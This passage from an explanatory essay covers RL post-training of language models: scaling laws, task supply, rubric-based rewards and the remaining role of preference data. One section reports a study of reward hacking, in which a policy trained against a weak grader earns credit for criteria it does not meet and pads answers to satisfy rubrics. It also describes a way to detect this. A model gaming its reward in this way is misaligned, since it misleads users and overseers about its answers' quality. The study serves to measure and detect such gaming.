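Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, do offer one. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and fitted:

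L(N, D) = c(N) / D^k(N)

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

L is the share of test problems that the policy gets wrong, D is the amount of training data, and c(N) is a constant for each model size. The exponent k grows with the number of parameters N but never exceeds K_max. k is half of K_max when N equals N₀, and three quarters of K_max when N is three times N₀. A fit to models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted the learning speed of the 72-billion-parameter model well, and the same formula fitted Llama models.

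The curve for D mostly measures the amount of training rather than the number of different problems. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues fixed the total number of training examples and varied how often each problem appeared. Using each problem 25 times did no significant harm, but using each 100 times led to overfitting. With a total of 50,000 examples, 2,000 problems used 25 times each would do about as well as 50,000 used once. A developer who buys new problems may therefore gain little over one who repeats the old ones. The formula also sets no minimum error, so it predicts that the policy will eventually solve every problem. In these experiments, the largest Qwen model reached about 59 percent and the largest Llama model about 50 percent.

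New tasks seem to help more when they are more varied. *CUA-Gym* (2026) trained a model to operate computer software using 1,400, 3,000 or 12,000 tasks, with the same starting model and settings. The larger sets gave better results throughout, and the run with 12,000 tasks showed no sign of levelling off. Three dataset sizes are too few to fit a scaling law, but the experiment comes closer than the S-curve to measuring the effect of adding tasks.

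### The work of writing tasks and tests

Comparisons go out of date as the policy changes, but a checker needs no new labels, because the right answer to a problem stays the same however the policy reaches it. Before the checker can be used, someone has to write a problem with a definite answer, confirm that answer, and make sure the tests accept every correct solution and reject faulty ones.

Tasks wear out too. In the algorithms that Khatri and colleagues and Tan and colleagues use, the policy learns from how each answer's reward differs from the average for that problem. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the problem teaches nothing. When the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that 16 independent answers all get the same reward is:

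p^16 + (1 − p)^16

This is nearly zero when p is 50 percent, 19 percent when p is 90 percent, and 85 percent when p is 99 percent. A problem that the policy solves only 1 percent of the time is also wasted 85 percent of the time. Developers therefore need problems that are hard but solvable, and harder ones as the policy improves. This helps explain why companies that used to sell labels now sell tasks, simulated environments and checking programs.

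Language models can write some of the problems. *VeriEvol* used programs to make existing problems harder and a separate process to look for mistakes in the answers. A model trained on the resulting problems with reinforcement learning scored 3.9 points higher than one trained on the originals. The harder problems accounted for 1.8 of those points, and checking the answers, which made the reward more reliable, accounted for 2.1.

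### Written criteria

Many useful answers have no single correct form. A doctor can list what good medical advice should contain, but can't write a program to test for it. In rubric-based training, each prompt comes with such a list. A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the likely cause, 3 points for explaining when to seek emergency care, and −2 points for recommending an unsafe dose. Total points can range from −2 to 8. An answer that names the cause and avoids the unsafe dose but omits the emergency advice gets 5 points, which becomes (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The expert writes the rubric once, and the grader can apply it to every answer the policy writes. The weights also record how much each quality matters, which comparisons alone can't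 do.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI tested how well this works. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They used either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) and checked the results with three stronger models.

With the weak grader, the reward rose sharply, but much of the increase was false. Three stronger models reviewed the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met since the last check. The share that all three rejected rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong grader, that share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and showed no upward trend.

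The two graders made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36 percent of cases, the answer met only some parts of the criterion. In 35 percent, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic.

On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.316 at the end of training and was still improving.

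A better grader can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Even when the policy was trained with the strong grader, models that judged answers by the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models that judged without it preferred the original policy. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this is because the criteria are mostly about whether an answer contains something. A longer answer with more claims can meet more of these criteria, even if some of its other claims are wrong.

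They also found a way to tell, without using stronger models, when to stop training. They put the rubric in the prompt, had the policy write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. A shrinking gap suggests that the policy has learned to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap correlated with the stronger models' scores at 0.91 to 0.97. This method can detect when a weak grader has stopped being useful, but it can't identify what the rubric leaves out.

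The experiment covers factual advice in medicine and science, so it provides little evidence about fiction, humour or tone. Rubrics may work worse there, since people often recognize good writing without being able to list what makes it good. The judges who worked without a rubric were also language models, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would also have preferred the original model.

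### What comparisons are still needed for

Checkers have replaced preference data for judging whether an answer is correct. When a mathematics problem has a known answer or a program has good tests, checking a solution is cheaper and more reliable than asking an annotator to choose between two.

The skills learned this way don't reliably carry over to other tasks. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics barely improved results in code and science, and it made larger models worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, and on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

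Chat quality in particular still benefits from a reward model. In *Where and What to Reward?*, a policy trained with a reward model on 5,000 chat prompts had a win rate of 61.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2, while two policies trained with checkers had win rates of 29.9 and 35.1 percent. The reward model also helped on tasks with right answers. Training with it on only 1,000 chat prompts raised the score on a mathematics test from 71.6 to 76.4 percent.

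Some systems that appear to have replaced human comparisons also still use them. ByteDance used checkers and known answers for reasoning tasks, but had neither for creative writing. For those tasks, a reward model trained on human comparisons chose the best of several answers as the reference that the policy's answers had to beat.
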